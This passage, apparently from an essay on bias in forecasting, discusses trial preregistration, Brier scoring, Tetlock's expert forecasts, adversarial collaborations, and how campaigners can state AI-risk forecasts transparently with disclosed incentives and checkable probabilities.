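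*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) examined large heart disease trials funded by the US government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main measure. After 2000, when researchers had to register the main measure in advance, only 2 of 25 (8 percent) did. Better standard care may explain part of the fall, since it leaves less room for improvement. But the size of the fall suggests that many earlier successes depended on choosing the measure afterward.

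Barrios and colleagues suggest that registration may be one reason sponsorship matters less in randomized drug trials than in observational studies, in which researchers only record what happens to people. If half of independent studies favored a drug, their figures imply that about 56 percent of sponsored randomized trials would too, compared with 96 percent of sponsored observational studies. Randomization itself probably explains some of this gap, because it leaves researchers fewer choices.

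Journals of the American Economic Association require researchers to register field experiments, but most research on technology and jobs uses existing records, which a researcher may have explored before filing an analysis plan. A plan is much more convincing when it covers data that do not exist yet, such as next year's payroll figures. Registration also does not correct for a question designed to produce good news. The robot federation's consultants could have registered their full method and still counted only the jobs that robots supported.

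### Keeping score

Forecasters who expect someone to check their record have a reason to be accurate. The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a question with a yes-or-no answer,

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster stated, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 every time.

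The best strategy under this rule is to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is *h* but states *s*. If the belief is right, the average score will be

*h*(1 − *h*) + (*s* − *h*)²

A forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is the uncertainty that no forecaster can avoid plus the square of the incentive bias, which is the gap between the probability the forecaster believes and the one they report. An economist who believes that mass layoffs have a 30 percent chance but says 10 percent should expect to score 0.04 worse than if they had said 30 percent.

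The penalty for shading a forecast shows up only over many questions. On any single question like this one, the shaded forecast has a 70 percent chance of scoring better, because the layoffs probably won't happen. It would take about 80 independent questions of the same kind to clearly distinguish the difference from luck. For a fair comparison, forecasters also have to answer the same questions, since anyone can score well on easy ones.

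In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 experts on politics and economics. As a group they did worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. The experts whom journalists consulted most were also less accurate than their obscure colleagues. Tetlock found that people who explained everything with one big idea made worse forecasts, and such people also tend to give confident, quotable interviews. Journalists may therefore just be selecting people who sound certain, rather than fame damaging anyone's judgment. Tetlock's experts answered anonymously, so their scores measure how well they judged events but not how much they shaded their views in public.

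Forecasts of rare events are the hardest to score. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent each year, and one expert says 5 percent while another says 1 percent. There is about a 60 percent chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe, and if they do, the expert who said 1 percent will get the better score every year. Rajan's fund managers could build a good record by hiding a small risk of disaster, and a reassuring forecaster can build one by understating such a risk without meaning to.

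Forecasts of distant events have a similar problem, because they can be scored only after the decision has been made. Forecasters can partly address this by answering nearer questions that bear on the distant one. Someone who expects AI to cause mass unemployment by 2040 could forecast the share of recent graduates who will have jobs in 2028. But being right about 2028 does not guarantee being right about 2040, and forecasters may disagree about which near-term signs matter.

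### Opponents who agree on a test

People with opposing views can sometimes design a study together, which stops either side from choosing a method that favors its own view. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalyzed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), they reported that happiness leveled off only among the least happy people.

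Joint work on AI risk has produced less agreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics. The worried group put the chance of AI ending or permanently crippling civilization by 2100 at roughly 20 percent, while the skeptics put it at about 0.1 percent. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much. Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together, but even the best of these would close only a small part of the gap.

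The method should work better for robots and jobs, where new data arrive every year. The International Federation of Robotics and its academic critics could agree now on which towns to compare, over which years, and what result would count against each side. That would prevent the federation from starting its count of car industry jobs in 2013, after a deep recession. The method's main weakness is that it is voluntary, and those with the most to lose from a fair test are the least likely to take part.

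Panels can draw on opposed interests without running a joint experiment, as the 1966 commission on automation did by including both union leaders and company heads. A finding that suits every member deserves more suspicion. For example, employers and unions might both be content with a report that protects current employees, and overlook the graduates whom companies no longer hire.

### Practice for people who communicate AI risk

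Writers and campaigners can adopt many of these remedies without waiting for a journal or a regulator. Suppose someone at a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation has written:

> Experts agree that AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years. Congress must act now.

Nobody could ever prove this wrong, because "could" is compatible with any outcome. It also hides who employs the writer, and it presents a demand as if it followed from the forecast. A better version would be:

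> I work for a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, and people give us more money when they are worried. I think there is a 15 percent chance that, by the end of 2031, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. I based this mostly on surveys of experts, who disagree widely. I would raise it to 30 percent if independent testers found by 2028 that a public model could guide untrained people through making a dangerous virus, and lower it to 5 percent if they did not. In 2023 I predicted an event of this size by 2025, and I was wrong. Separately, I think Congress should require outside testing of new models, and I would support that even if the risk were 5 percent.

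The first sentence gives the employer and the direction of the incentive, which is more informative than the employer's name alone. People in the coin experiment exaggerated more after a disclosure, so the writer should settle on the probability before writing that sentence. It is even better if the publisher prints the funding next to the article.

The forecast gives the probability and the date in one sentence, so it takes effort to quote it without them. The writer should still check the headline. An employee of an AI company who held the same belief could truthfully write that there is an 85 percent chance of no such event, which sounds reassuring. Giving both the chance that the event will happen and the chance that it won't keeps the choice of wording from swaying readers.

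Saying what would change the estimate also helps check it. If a writer would move to 30 percent if testers found the danger and to 5 percent if they didn't, a current estimate of 15 percent implies a 40 percent chance that they will find it. A writer who thinks they almost certainly will should already be close to 30 percent.

The admission about 2023 is useful only as part of a full record. Communicators can keep a public list of all their forecasts, including those nobody noticed, and mark each wrong one as too alarming or too calm, so that readers can adjust the next forecast for any bias.

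The last two sentences of the statement separate what the writer believes from what the writer wants. A reader can accept the 15 percent forecast and still oppose mandatory testing because of its cost. Saying the policy would be worthwhile even at 5 percent also reduces the writer's temptation to inflate the forecast to win the argument.

Allies need the same checks as opponents. A campaigner who discounts Peter McCrory's calm forecast about jobs because he works for Anthropic should mention that Dario Amodei works there too when quoting Amodei's warnings. One way to test for favoritism is to imagine that an opponent had written an ally's study and ask whether its sample, funding and missing data would still seem acceptable.
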